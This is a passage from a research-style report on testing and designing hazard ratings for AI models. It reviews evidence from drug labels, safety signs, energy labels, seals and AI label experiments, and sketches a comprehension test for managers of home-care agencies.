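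*Pictograms for safer medication handling by health care workers* gives a lower international pass mark of 66.7% under ISO 9186-1, the standard for testing such signs. *Safety sign comprehension of fiberboard industry employees* tested 22 signs on factory workers. Only 13 reached 67%, and five of those exceeded 85%. For the sign that warns of an overhead obstacle, 35% of workers chose the right meaning, 39% thought it warned of falling objects and 20% thought it warned of bright light.

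The workers chose from a list of meanings, which probably helped them. *In Compliance Magazine* reports that the 2022 revision of the ANSI standard dropped multiple-choice testing as outdated. People who see a sign on a wall have no such list, and neither does a manager who sees a grade on a vendor's website.

The ANSI draft's limit on dangerous misreadings would be worth copying for AI ratings. Suppose 90% of managers correctly interpret "Very Good", but the other 10% all think it means nobody needs to check the assistant's advice. With enough participants, the label would meet an 85% target under the FDA's rule. It would rightly fail under the ANSI draft because too many managers misread it dangerously.

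### Trials of the drug facts box

The FDA's studies show whether people understand one label, but they have no control group, so they can't show whether a different label would do better. *Using a Drug Facts Box to Communicate Drug Benefits and Harms*, by Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch (2009), reports two randomised trials that made that comparison. American adults saw real advertisements for prescription drugs with either the usual small print or a drug facts box in its place. A drug facts box is a short table of results from a drug's trials, such as how many people out of 100 felt better with the drug and how many with a placebo.

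In one trial, 70% of people who had the box recognised that one of two heartburn drugs was much more effective, compared with 8% of those who had the small print. In the other, 72% of people with the box correctly stated how much a cholesterol drug reduced their risk, compared with 9% of the control group. These effects are huge for a change of layout, but the small print was a very weak comparison because it did not give people the figures they needed.

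System cards resemble the small print in this respect, so a short table of results for two AI products might help buyers a great deal. But some of the benefit may not carry over from drugs to AI. A heartburn drug trial measures what happens to people with heartburn, so readers with heartburn can apply the result directly to themselves. A deployer learns little from a rate of violating answers until she knows how often her own product will face the kinds of prompts that produce them.

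### What studies of AI labels have measured

Fischer and colleagues interviewed 16 people about a label modelled on the EU energy label. It graded two image-recognition models on accuracy, robustness, speed and power use, and gave each model an overall grade. The interviewees liked the label. One compared using it to shopping for a washing machine, and many thought it would speed up decisions.

Participants also misread the label. It used robustness to mean resistance to deliberately distorted images, but one person thought it meant that the model rarely hallucinates, even though the model was an image classifier and doesn't generate text. Several could not work out how the separate results produced the overall grade, or what the colours were relative to. A few didn't notice that the icons were colour-coded until they saw the second label. Fischer and colleagues conclude that the label is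 too technical for non-experts and too shallow for experts.

These interviews are good at revealing what can go wrong, but not how often it does. Eleven of the 16 interviewees rated themselves as AI engineers or experts, four as users of AI services and one as a beginner. All of them knew something about AI, so the home-care manager would probably have found the label harder to understand than they did. The researchers had also designed the label they were testing. The Lamarr Institute's *AI Labels* reports that half of the interviewees doubted whether the bodies that might issue such labels would be objective. The institute, where several of the researchers work, recommends a larger, quantitative study.

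The length of a model card also affects how people judge it. Vanessa Bracamonte and colleagues showed non-experts shorter and longer versions of a card. According to the summary in *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025), people found the longer versions less understandable, but the short one made the AI seem slightly less trustworthy. This makes the choice of length awkward for a designer who wants to please readers, but less so for one who wants to inform them, because a small loss of trust does no harm when people trusted the AI too much. People can also find a card understandable without understanding it, and can be quite sure of a wrong answer.

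Bogucka and colleagues ran a larger experiment. They designed a one-page card that lists an AI system's benefits, risks, safeguards and legal risk level, and compared it with a full report on the same subjects. The 235 participants were 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the American public. Each participant read about two systems, a supermarket checkout that recognises faces and a car park camera that reads number plates, using the card for one and the report for the other. After reading each document, they wrote an email arguing for or against using the system.

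Two of the researchers, who did not know which document each writer had read, scored the emails from 1 to 5:

| Readers | With the report | With the card |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2.17 | 3.53 |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 |
| General public | 1.91 | 2.92 |

Members of the public also needed less time with the card (about five and a half minutes) than with the report (about six and a half), and 70% of them preferred the card. The compliance experts, who are the closest of the three groups to deployers, gained about as much from the card as the developers did.

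A high score meant that an email was specific, made a clear recommendation and gave varied arguments. Scoring emails this way is better than asking people whether they liked the card, but it doesn't measure whether they understood it correctly. Writers could either support or oppose the system, so there was no wrong answer, and somebody who misjudged how serious a risk was could still write a well-argued email. An early version of the card had a reading level suited to 16- and 17-year-olds, well above the limit the FDA recommends for medicines.

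Before they see any label, people may have little sense of which AI systems are riskier. Lima, Gil Gasiola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Citizens Agree with the EU AI Act?*, surveyed 1,421 people in Germany, France, Spain and the United States about 48 uses of AI. These included uses that the Act treats as minimal risk, such as summarising books, and uses that it bans, such as inferring students' emotions in class. Each person rated the risk that four of the uses posed to 13 rights and values, such as health, liberty and the environment, from 0 (none) to 6 (extreme).

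On average, people considered all 48 uses moderately risky. The biggest difference between the banned uses and the minimal-risk ones was 0.67 points, for the risk to liberty. If people had agreed with the Act, the banned uses would have scored around 6 and the minimal-risk ones between 0 and 2.

The descriptions were only a sentence long, and Lima and colleagues suggest that people may have pictured several versions of each system and answered cautiously. The study didn't show participants a label, so it didn't test whether one would help. But its results suggest that label designers can't assume readers know roughly how risky a product is. If a manager already assumes that every AI system is moderately risky, she will learn nothing new from the word "moderate" on a label. A comparison with a familiar product would be more useful.

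Other researchers have asked people what a label should contain. *Building Trust* (2026) describes five online meetings in which 159 Michigan residents spent five and a half hours learning about and discussing AI in health care. Each participant then divided 21 points among ten items for a label. Privacy got the most points (500), followed by whether the tool works for all groups of patients (439) and whether it meets standards for safety and effectiveness (432).

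The study measured participants' preferences. Many gave safety and effectiveness less weight because they assumed someone had checked both thoroughly before a hospital used the tool. The researchers point out that this isn't always true. An issuer who designed a label purely from these preferences could therefore leave out what people most need to know, because people mistakenly believe they already know it.

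### What "High", "Critical" and "safe" suggest

People attach their own meanings to words, even when somebody has defined them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses "very likely" for a probability above 90%, "likely" for above 66%, "unlikely" for below 33% and "very unlikely" for below 10%. David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por tested these terms in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009) by asking volunteers to read sentences from an IPCC report and estimate the probability that each one conveyed.

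The estimates varied widely and were generally closer to 50% than the definitions allow, even among people who could look the definitions up. They improved when the sentence gave the numerical range next to the word. Budescu and colleagues later found the same pattern in a 24-country study.

The result should apply directly to a claim such as "this assistant is unlikely to give harmful advice". On the IPCC's scale, "unlikely" covers both an assistant that gives harmful advice in one of every four conversations and one that does so in one of every 10,000. A manager could read the word as "hardly ever" and a colleague could read it as "about a third of the time", and both could claim to have understood it.

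Product names can mislead in the same way. Eric Teoh of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, surveyed about 2,000 drivers for *What's in a Name?* (2020). He gave them the names of driver-assistance systems, without the makers' names, and asked what would be safe to do while using each one. All the systems required the driver to keep watching the road. For "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel. For each of the other names, such as "Super Cruise" and "ProPilot Assist", a third or fewer thought so.

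Cadillac designed Super Cruise for hands-free driving on certain motorways, while Tesla told Autopilot drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. The names therefore gave people roughly the wrong idea of what each system allowed. Most of those surveyed did not own such a car, and owners may learn better from the manual or from experience. But a deployer choosing an AI product is in the same position as the people surveyed, because she sees the product's name and grade before using it.

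Three words that buyers meet in AI ratings could cause similar trouble:

- **"High"** is a level of dangerous capability in OpenAI's scheme, while "high-risk" is a category of use in EU law. A model can be High in the first and run inside a product that is nowhere near high-risk in the second. A manager who knows neither definition might take "High capability" as a compliment.
- **"Critical"** sounds like an instruction to stop using the product, although OpenAI's rating of that name is mostly a constraint on OpenAI itself.
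- **"Safe"** gives no level of harm at all, and people tend to read a lot into official approval. When Schwartz and Woloshin surveyed 2,944 American adults for *Communicating Uncertainties About Prescription Drugs to the Public* (2011), 39% believed that the FDA approves only "extremely effective" drugs. A quarter believed that it approves only drugs without serious side effects.

The interpretations of "High" and "Critical" suggested here are guesses, because the experiments were about probabilities and cars, not AI ratings. An issuer could check them in an afternoon by asking twenty managers what the words mean. Until then, it could print the meaning beside the word, such as "Critical for cybersecurity: this model could help someone attack well-defended computers. This does not rate the model's advice to clients."

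### A test for the home-care label

None of the AI studies described above showed deployers a hazard rating and scored their conclusions against a target set in advance, so these studies provide no evidence that any published AI hazard rating has passed such a test. The methods used for medicines and safety signs would make such a test fairly easy to design.

Participants should be people who choose or manage software for small care agencies and have no AI specialist to ask. The issuer should recruit them through care associations, since volunteers from AI mailing lists will know too much. A short test would identify people who struggle with reading or arithmetic. They should make up about a third of the sample, and the issuer should report their results separately.

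In a first round, 150 managers each see one of three versions of the ratings, chosen at random. All three show Assistants A and B, with one result for all hazards and another for medicines. The first version has only the grades, and the second adds percentages. The third gives rates as "4 in every 1,000 hazardous test questions" and explains in a sentence what a hazardous question is. Bogucka and colleagues note that frequencies like this help people who struggle with numbers. Fifty managers per version are too few to detect small differences, but enough to detect one as large as those in the drug facts box trials.

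In a second round, 300 new managers see only the best version of the label. An interviewer asks them about scenarios involving Rosa, who runs another agency, and follows each answer with "Why do you say that?" The managers can look at the label throughout.

| Question | Correct conclusion | Dangerous misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Most of the risky questions from Rosa's clients are about tablets. A has the better overall grade, and B has the better grade for medicines. Which would give them fewer unsafe answers? | B | A, because its overall grade is better |
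| A gave unsafe answers to 0.4% of hazardous test questions. Rosa's clients start 10,000 conversations a month. How many unsafe answers should she expect? | She can't tell without knowing how many conversations are hazardous | So few that nobody needs to check |
| The tester examined A in October, and the vendor replaced the model in November. Does the grade still apply? | Not necessarily, so she should ask for a new test | Yes, it is the same product |
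| A is rated Very Good overall. Can it decide how much of a new medicine a client should take? | The grade does not show that | Yes |

Before the second round, the issuer publishes two rules for passing. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval for correct answers must be at least 85% on every question, and the upper end of the interval for dangerous misreadings must be at most 5%.

Suppose 265 of the 300 managers answer the question about tablets correctly. That is 88%, which sounds like a pass. A common approximation for the lower end of the interval is:

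0.883 − 1.96 × √(0.883 × 0.117 / 300) ≈ 0.847

The exact method, which the FDA used for naloxone, gives about 84%. Both results are below 85%, so the label fails. It would have passed with three more correct answers, for a total of 268. An issuer will be tempted to argue about those three answers, so it should publish the rule before the test.

The second rule is stricter than it looks. If 15 of the 300 managers made a dangerous misreading, the rate in the sample would be exactly 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 8%. To be reasonably sure that the true rate is no more than 5%, the issuer could allow at most seven such misreadings.

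A good label can also fail by chance. If 90% of all managers would answer a question correctly, a study of 300 has only about a 70% chance of showing that the rate is at least 85%. With 400 managers, the chance rises to about 82%. Because the label has to pass on four questions, a larger study would be worth the money. After a failure, the issuer should read the managers' explanations, rewrite the label and test it on different people.

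The same managers could then decide whether A or B suits their own agency, and an expert could check their decisions, as in a self-selection study. They should do this last, because thinking about their own clients first could affect their answers about Rosa.

The issuer can test a label's layout and wording once, using invented assistants like A and B, and then use the same label for any number of real ones. Testing every product separately could take too long, since the naloxone interviews took about ten weeks and an AI vendor may have replaced its model by the end of such a study. The issuer would need a new test only if it changed the wording, added a new kind of result or started selling to a different kind of reader.

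## Do labels lead buyers to better choices?

A label that passes a comprehension test can still fail to help a deployer's clients, because the buyer may understand it and then choose on price. A label can also make buyers trust a system too much. If the home-care manager sees a good grade and stops checking the assistant's answers, the label has raised her trust without improving her decisions. A useful label leads to a calibrated choice, meaning that the buyer responds to real differences in quality or risk and relies on the system neither too much nor too little.

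Researchers can tell whether a buyer's choice matches the quality of the products only if they know that quality. Most experiments on AI labels use invented products, which have no real quality, so they can show that a label changes people's minds but not that it improves their choices.

### A market with bad systems in it

Erlei and colleagues' simulated market is the main exception. Each of 330 people made 30 decisions, such as whether a patch of skin looked cancerous, whether to approve a loan, or whether a hotel review was fake. They could make each decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Every correct answer earned them 30 coins, worth about ten US cents, and they learned immediately whether they were right. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Based on earlier studies, the researchers expected people to be right about 55% of the time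 on their own.

Three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad, depending on the group. Some groups saw only the systems' names, while others also saw an accuracy score for each. All the good systems had high scores, but so did a third of the bad ones, whose training data were too poor for the test result to hold up elsewhere. Real buyers have the same problem when a vendor advertises a flattering benchmark result.

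Bayes' rule, which shows how to revise a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the best possible use of the score. If a share *λ* of the systems is bad, the chance that a high-scoring system is good is:

P(good | high score) = (1 − *λ*) / ((1 − *λ*) + *λ*/3)

When six out of ten systems are bad, the chance that a high-scoring system is good is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2), or two thirds. Somebody who always delegates to a high-scoring system can then expect to be right 65% of the time, compared with 55% when deciding alone. Without scores, a randomly picked system is right only 45% of the time, so deciding alone is better. The table compares these expectations with what people did when they delegated.

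| Bad systems out of ten | Expected accuracy, random pick | Expected accuracy, high score | Delegated to a bad system, no scores | Delegated to a bad system, with scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 32.1% | 5.5% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 56.6% | 34.6% |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 92.2% | 84.5% |

The scores helped people avoid bad systems. In the market with six bad systems, people who saw scores earned about 24 more coins per ten decisions, or nearly one extra correct answer, and in the market with three they earned about 36 more. With nine bad systems, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

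Erlei and colleagues conclude that people used the scores less well as bad systems became more common. They report that people picked bad systems 15 percentage points too often when six of the ten systems were bad, and 55 points too often when nine were. Their baseline seems to have been the share of all ten systems that were bad but high-scoring (20% and 30%). However, somebody who picks at random among only the high-scoring systems will choose a bad one 33% of the time with six bad systems and 75% with nine. People chose bad systems only about 1 and 10 points more often than that, so they mostly used the score sensibly, but the score itself became less informative. With three bad systems, the same method would lead people to pick a bad one about 12.5% of the time, and it isn't clear how they got down to 5.5%.

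People did much worse at deciding whether to use AI at all. Showing the scores had no clear effect on how often they delegated. Across the groups with and without scores, people delegated about 60% of decisions when three systems were bad, though they should have delegated all of them. When nine were bad, they delegated about a third, though they should have delegated none. They also learned little over the 30 rounds, even with instant feedback. A manager who hears about a dangerous answer months later, if ever, will probably learn even less.

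Another group of 30 people faced nine bad systems and one good one. They saw both the accuracy score and the training data quality, so they could identify the good system with certainty. They still delegated only 57.7% of their decisions to AI and earned about 20% less than they would have by delegating everything. Overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and a lingering distrust of AI could all explain this, but the experiment can't separate them, and the group was small.

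Even so, people who had full information but faced a market with nine bad systems did only about as well on average as people who saw only accuracy scores in a market with three. Removing bad products from the market may help buyers as much as giving them full information about every product, which favours combining a minimum standard with a simple label.

The market was simpler than a real one. The bad systems were much worse than tossing a coin, and a mistake cost the participant ten cents rather than harming a client. The experiment tested only accuracy labels, so it provides no direct evidence on hazard ratings.

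### Seals and trust

Experiments on seals have a more basic limitation. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 302 people who matched the Swiss population in age and gender. Each person chose one low-stakes use of AI, such as recommending music, and one high-stakes use, such as screening job applicants. They rated their trust in each system from 0 to 100, learned about Switzerland's Digital Trust Label, and then rated the same systems again as if the systems had received the label.

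Average trust rose from 49 to 58 for high-stakes uses and from 67 to 73 for low-stakes ones, and willingness to use the systems also rose. But the study had no control group, and people who have just read about a seal may guess that the researchers expect a higher second rating.

De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, avoided this problem by choosing at random who saw the seal. They ran three experiments with 128, 232 and 846 participants. In the first, people imagined applying for a job at a company that used an AI system to evaluate applications. The seal raised their trust in the system's competence by 0.95 points on a seven-point scale, and their intention to use such systems by 1.10 points.

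The second experiment added a longer version of the seal that listed seven principles of trustworthy AI. Trust in the system's competence was 2.1 points higher with the short seal than with no seal, and 2.6 points higher with the long one. The added text described the kind of standard the system had met, but not how often the system rejected a good candidate. The increase was smaller, about 0.8 points, in the largest experiment, which used a sample designed to represent the British population. The effect was about the same for job applications as for music recommendations, whereas Scharowski and colleagues had found a larger effect when the stakes were high.

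None of these systems existed, and participants had no information about their performance. The experiments therefore show that a seal makes people trust a product they know nothing else about. That helps buyers if the seal is reliable, but a lax seal might raise trust just as much. Some of the 12 people whom Scharowski and colleagues interviewed warned that a seal without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust". If both of the home-care manager's assistants had the seal, she might well trust both more, including the one that gives four times as many violating answers.

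A better experiment would use two real assistants, one good and one poor, and show each with a seal to half the participants. Participants would work with an assistant and decide which of its answers to accept. A useful seal would increase reliance on the good assistant without making people accept more wrong answers. Any increase in wrong answers accepted from the poor assistant when it carried the seal would measure the damage a mistaken certification can do.

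### Products without a label

Whether a voluntary label can work depends largely on what buyers assume about unlabelled products. In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) showed 100 German speakers a series of invented smart fridges and voice assistants. Some had a traffic-light label (green for high trustworthiness, yellow for intermediate, red for low), and others had no label. Pfeuffer told participants that the colour summed up seven criteria from the European Commission, but assigned the labels at random.

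Trust, acceptance and intention to use the product all rose from red to yellow to green. People were also willing to pay more for a product with a better colour. People who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly reacted more strongly to both green and red. Testing a label only on enthusiasts may therefore overstate its effect on the people who most need it.

The most important result for policy is that people rated products without a label about the same as those with a yellow one. An earlier experiment by Pfeuffer, with 102 people and a data protection label, found the same. If buyers behave like this in a real market, the maker of a red product can improve its standing by leaving the label off. The maker of a yellow product gains nothing from displaying it, so eventually only green labels would appear.

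According to the full disclosure principle, buyers should assume that a seller who stays silent has something to hide. Pfeuffer's participants did not assume this, but they had no reason to think that sellers had chosen to leave the labels off. Pfeuffer argues for compulsory graded labels, and the result supports making them compulsory. It is weaker evidence for the particular label, because participants did not know what a product needed to be rated green or how the seven criteria were combined into one colour.

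A less drastic solution might be to show buyers when a product has no label. In their largest experiment, de Almeida and colleagues asked everyone to rate two systems and told them when a system had not received the seal. People who saw one system with the seal and one without trusted the competence of the unlabelled one slightly less than people who saw two unlabelled systems, by 0.3 points out of seven. Their intention to use it was lower by about as much. No vendor will advertise that its product is untested, but a public register or a comparison website could list every well-known product and print "not tested" beside those without a result.

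If buyers became suspicious of unlabelled products, they would also avoid good ones whose makers can't afford a test. An issuer that wants to encourage this suspicion therefore has to make testing cheap enough for small companies.

### A label can change how a product feels to use

An experiment on energy labels suggests that customers may not notice a wrong grade even after they use the product. Klesel and Messer (2026), in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, asked 365 British employees to choose between two chatbots, one with five stars for performance and the other with three. About half of the participants saw only the stars. The rest also saw an energy grade from A to G, which was F for the five-star chatbot and B for the three-star one.

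The share of people who chose the three-star chatbot rose from 4.7% with stars alone to 39.3% with the energy grade. This roughly eightfold increase is a very large effect for one extra line on a label. The paper's headline figure, a more than twelvefold increase, is for the odds, meaning the number of people who chose the chatbot for every person who didn't. Those rose from about 1 to 20 to about 13 to 20. The effect was stronger among people who cared more about the environment.

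Both chatbots ran on the same model, GPT-4o mini. But among people who had seen the energy grades, those who chose the efficient chatbot were less satisfied with it (median score 5.33, against 6.00) and rated its answers slightly worse (5.00, against 5.33). Klesel and Messer call this a placebo effect, in which people expected a three-star chatbot to be worse and experienced it that way.

That is a plausible explanation, but the experiment doesn't prove it. People chose their own chatbot, so the 68 who picked the efficient one may have differed from the 105 who didn't. Someone who worries about AI's energy use may be harder to please with any AI. To rule this out, researchers would have to assign the star ratings at random, without giving people a choice.

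If expectations do shape experience, customer satisfaction is a poor way to check a rating. Staff may notice every clumsy sentence from an assistant with a bad grade but overlook an invented symptom from one with a good grade. The home-care manager could guard against this by having a nurse review a sample of answers without knowing which assistant wrote them.

The energy result also suggests that buyers will give up some performance for another benefit if they can see it. A hazard grade beside a capability grade might have a similar effect, though probably a smaller one, because British shoppers have seen A-to-G energy labels for decades but most have never seen a hazard rating for software. Participants were also choosing a chatbot for a single, unimportant task. Klesel and Messer warn against applying their result to medical, legal or financial decisions, where people may be much less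 willing to give up two stars.

### From the laboratory to the supermarket

People in an experiment have to look at the label and are under no pressure to hurry. A large French trial shows how much this can matter. In *Effects of front-of-pack labels on the nutritional quality of supermarket food purchases*, Dubois, Albuquerque and colleagues (2020) tested four nutrition labels at the request of the French health authorities. They chose 60 supermarkets at random, assigned each label to ten of them, and left the other 20 unchanged. Over ten weeks they attached 1.9 million labels to 1,266 products and analysed about 1.67 million purchases.

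The effects of the food labels were on average 17 times smaller than in comparable laboratory studies. The most successful label was Nutri-Score, which grades food from A to E on a coloured scale. It raised the nutritional quality of people's purchases of labelled foods by 2.5%.

In one of the laboratory studies, people ordered food for their household from a paper catalogue, then unexpectedly had to order again from the same catalogue with a nutrition label on every product. They had to buy some of what they chose, so the difference between the laboratory and shop results isn't simply that laboratory choices are imaginary. Labels that suddenly appear in a catalogue are hard to miss, while supermarket shoppers have habits, children and limited time. Many products in the shops also had no label, because EU law did not allow the government to force manufacturers to use one.

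Nutri-Score increased purchases of the healthiest third of foods in each category by 14%, but it did not reduce purchases of the least healthy third. Unlabelled foods did not lose sales either, which fits Pfeuffer's finding that people don't hold a missing label against a product. Choosing slightly healthier food is still a benefit, but these results are discouraging for hazard labels, whose main purpose is to steer buyers away from the worst products. A minimum standard could remove those products without relying on buyers to read labels.

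Nutri-Score also worked better in categories where products differed more in nutritional quality, which is another reason for an AI label to focus on results that vary widely between products.

The trial is good evidence that laboratory results can greatly exaggerate the effect of a label, but the 17-fold drop was measured on groceries, and it would be a mistake to apply it to every result about AI labels. If the effect in the energy-grade experiment shrank that much, the increase of about 35 percentage points would become 2 points, though nobody knows whether it would. A shopper picks a yoghurt in seconds, while a home-care manager may spend days choosing an assistant that her agency will use for years, so she has a strong reason to read the label. But she must weigh it against the price, the contract and whether the assistant works with her scheduling software.

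### What businesses pay for

Spending data can at least show whether businesses buy the most capable AI. Ramp, an American corporate card and expense software company, tracks its customers' AI spending. Nolan (2026), in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*, reports its figures for July 2026. Anthropic's Fable 5, which many people then considered the most advanced model on the market, accounted for only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending on its models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at about half the price of Fable 5, accounted for 25% of the tokens that businesses bought from OpenAI.

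Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, concludes that businesses won't pay extra for the best model when a cheaper one is good enough. These businesses may be matching the model to the task, since a firm doesn't need the most capable model to summarise meetings. But the data don't show what the firms used the models for or how well the models worked, so some firms may also have bought cheap models for work that was too difficult for those models.

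Over the same period, the share of businesses spending money on AI that paid for platforms with access to open-weight and Chinese models rose from 4.5% in January to 6.1% in July. CAISI had warned the previous September that DeepSeek was vulnerable to hijacking. The rise does not show that buyers ignored the warning, because the platforms offer many models, and a firm may have chosen one that CAISI did not criticise, or used DeepSeek for work in which hijacking was impossible. The share might also have risen faster without the warning.

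Two of Nolan's examples show how organisations with their own specialists choose. Thomson Reuters moved some document review from Claude to a model it had developed from Alibaba's Qwen. Harvey, which sells AI to lawyers, built a model on Moonshot's Kimi K3 and reported that its model did better than Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on complex legal tasks. Both companies could adapt a model to particular work and judge the results themselves. A small care agency can't do this, so it has more use for a label, but these firms' spending is weak evidence of how the agency would respond to one.

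Ramp's figures cover only its own customers in the United States, and they record payments but not the reasons for them. No purchasing data yet show what happens to an AI product's sales when its safety grade changes.

### Can a danger rating attract buyers?

Warnings sometimes make a product more appealing. In *Forbidden Fruit Versus Tainted Fruit* (1996), the psychologists Brad Bushman and Angela Stack found that warning labels increased people's interest in violent television programmes. For *Age and Violent-Content Labels Make Video Games Forbidden Fruits for Youth* (2009), Marije Nije Bijvank and colleagues showed 310 children and teenagers in the Netherlands descriptions of invented video games with different age and content labels. A higher age limit or a warning of violence made the games more attractive, even to seven- and eight-year-olds.

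Psychologists often explain this by reactance, the urge to do something because somebody is trying to prevent it. A care manager choosing software for her agency is unlikely to feel much of this urge. A teenager may also want a game partly for its violence, whereas nobody wants an assistant that gives bad advice about medication. In Pfeuffer's experiment, a red light made people less willing to use a product.

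A more likely problem for AI is that buyers will take a hazard rating as proof that a model is powerful. If a model is rated "Critical" for cybersecurity because it can break into well-defended networks, a buyer may reasonably conclude that it is also good at writing software. This is partly correct, because the two tasks share many skills. A security company looking for flaws in its own systems may even buy the model mainly for its ability to break into networks. But the rating could also make the model more appealing to a care agency that has no use for hacking or programming skills.

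The spending data are weak evidence against a strong effect of this kind. According to Nolan, the American government had briefly suspended foreign access to Fable 5 on national security grounds. Even after such a dramatic warning, businesses bought relatively little of it. But the high price may have outweighed any attraction, and nobody knows how much they would have bought without the publicity.

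An issuer could cheaply test whether a "Critical" rating makes care managers trust an assistant's medical advice more by showing them the same assistant with and without the rating and asking which tasks they would give it. If the rating did increase their trust, the issuer would need to change its wording.

### The missing evidence on organisations

None of these experiments tested organisations choosing AI systems. Most participants were members of the public who imagined using a product. In the MyJob experiments, they played job applicants being judged by the system, not the employer buying it. Klesel and Messer recruited employees, but each chose a chatbot for a single task of their own.

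An organisation may respond to labels differently. Several people may share the decision, and one of them can insist on reading the small print. A council can also write a minimum grade into a tender, so the label would have an effect even if most of the staff never saw it. But the person who signs the contract may want a seal mainly as protection against blame, and then has little reason to ask what it covers. These are reasonable guesses, and the experiments can't show which is right.

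Care associations or public purchasing bodies could find out by running their own trial. They could randomly assign agencies looking for an AI assistant to two equal groups, giving one group a comparative label and the other the vendors' usual documents. Researchers would record which product each agency bought, which tasks it gave the assistant and how closely staff checked the answers. They would also need to test the assistants on each agency's typical questions to see whether the label led to better choices or only different ones.

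The trial might have to be large. Suppose half of the agencies would choose the safer assistant without a label. The researchers would need just under 400 agencies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 60%, and almost 10,000 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a rise to 52%. A trial within one country's care sector could find a large effect on purchases but would probably miss a small one. Researchers might learn more by studying how agencies supervise the assistants, because every agency that buys one makes hundreds of decisions about which answers to check.

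## When does it help to state a rating in money?

Most managers have more practice at comparing sums of money than at comparing grades or violation rates. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Leaders Should Know About Measuring AI Project Value*, Eric Siegel argues that managers need to know how much money a model will make or save, but AI specialists give them technical measures such as precision, which show how much better the model does than guessing. In his example, credit card fraud detection, a bank can work out what each fraud costs, but a home-care agency has no such figure for an unsafe answer about medication.

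Buyers of water heaters and cars have had cost figures on labels for years, and researchers have tested when those figures help.

### Running costs and fuel bills

The unit on a label can mislead buyers even before anyone converts it into money. American car labels long gave fuel economy in miles per gallon. In *The MPG Illusion* (2008), Richard Larrick and Jack Soll show that people badly misjudge what an improvement in this figure is worth. The fuel a car uses is the distance divided by its miles per gallon, so over 10,000 miles:

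- going from 12 to 14 miles per gallon cuts fuel use from 833 gallons to 714, a saving of 119
- going from 28 to 40 miles per gallon cuts it from 357 gallons to 250, a saving of 107.

Larrick and Soll asked 171 people which of two plans would save a town the most fuel. One replaced 100 cars that got 15 miles per gallon with cars that got 19, and the other replaced 100 cars that got 34 with cars that got 44. The first plan saves about twice as much fuel, but only 25% of people who saw only miles per gallon chose it, compared with 64% of those who also saw gallons per 100 miles.

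An AI vendor could create the same illusion by advertising how many hazardous questions its assistant answers for each unsafe answer. An improvement from 250 to 500 sounds much bigger than one from 50 to 60. But if clients ask 600 hazardous questions a year, the first prevents 1.2 unsafe answers and the second prevents 2. A rate such as "4 unsafe answers per 1,000 hazardous questions" is less misleading, because a buyer can multiply it by her own number of questions.

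A label can also state the cost in money, so that readers don't have to do the multiplication themselves. Newell and Siikamäki (2013), in *Nudging Energy Efficiency Behavior*, asked about 1,200 American homeowners to choose between water heaters, and gave each person one of 12 kinds of label. They then calculated how much more people would pay upfront to save a dollar in later energy costs, adjusting for how strongly each person preferred money now to money later. Someone who wants the lowest total cost should be willing to pay up to one dollar.

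| What the label showed | Extra price people would pay to save $1 |
|---|---|
| Yearly running cost | $0.80 |
| Running cost, the range for similar models, and energy use (the standard American label) | $1.04 |
| The standard label plus the Energy Star seal | $1.50 |

The running cost was the most useful piece of information. The seal made people spend more on efficiency than it would save them, and an A-to-G grade had a similar effect. Andor, Gerster and Sommer report much the same from about 5,000 households in *Consumer Inattention, Heuristic Thinking and the Role of Energy Labels*. Adding the yearly cost to the EU label led to more efficient choices, and most people valued a better letter beyond the money it would save them. A grade therefore persuades as well as informs. That may be welcome on a hazard label, since much of the harm falls on people other than the buyer, but it could lead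 an accountant with hardly any hazardous conversations to overpay for an A.

These purchases were imaginary, as were those in a UK government experiment in which labels with a lifetime running cost in place of kilowatt-hours raised efficient choices by 5% to 14%. *Energy labels that make cents* (2018), by the Behavioural Economics Team of the Australian Government, reports a less encouraging result from a real shop. Nearly 40,000 visitors to an online retailer saw popular appliances with no energy label, with the standard label in stars and kilowatt-hours, or with a label that replaced the kilowatt-hours with dollars. The share of visitors who bought one of the more efficient appliances was 1.01% without a label, 1.23% with the standard label and 1.18% with the dollar label. The labels may have helped a little, but the dollars did no better than the kilowatt-hours.

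The wording may partly explain the poor result. The dollar label showed how much shoppers could "avoid losing" compared with a one-star model, and the Australian team suspects that this confused people who were used to adverts about saving. The trial is therefore stronger evidence against that phrase than against money figures in general.

### Whose costs?

Stating a running cost helps only if the figure is close to what the buyer will pay. Davis and Metcalf (2014), in *Does Better Information Lead to Better Choices?*, calculate that the same medium-sized air conditioner costs $28 a year to run in Washington State and $316 in Florida, because Florida is much hotter and electricity costs more there. The standard label gives buyers in both states the same national average.

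Davis and Metcalf asked 2,440 people to make three imaginary purchases and showed half of them energy costs for their own state. These local figures barely changed the average efficiency people chose, but people in states with expensive energy chose more efficient products, and people in states with cheap energy chose less efficient ones. The local figures cut the lifetime cost of an air conditioner by about $10 on average, and by about $23 in the most expensive states.

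Afterwards, more than half of the participants weren't sure whether the costs they had seen used national or state electricity prices. Only 17% of those who had seen state costs knew that the prices were for their state. They had used the large number on the label without asking where it came from. Buyers would probably treat a dollar figure on an AI label the same way, and that figure could be much less accurate. The air conditioner's cost varies about elevenfold between states, while the share of hazardous conversations could easily vary fortyfold between a quiet office and a medical helpline.

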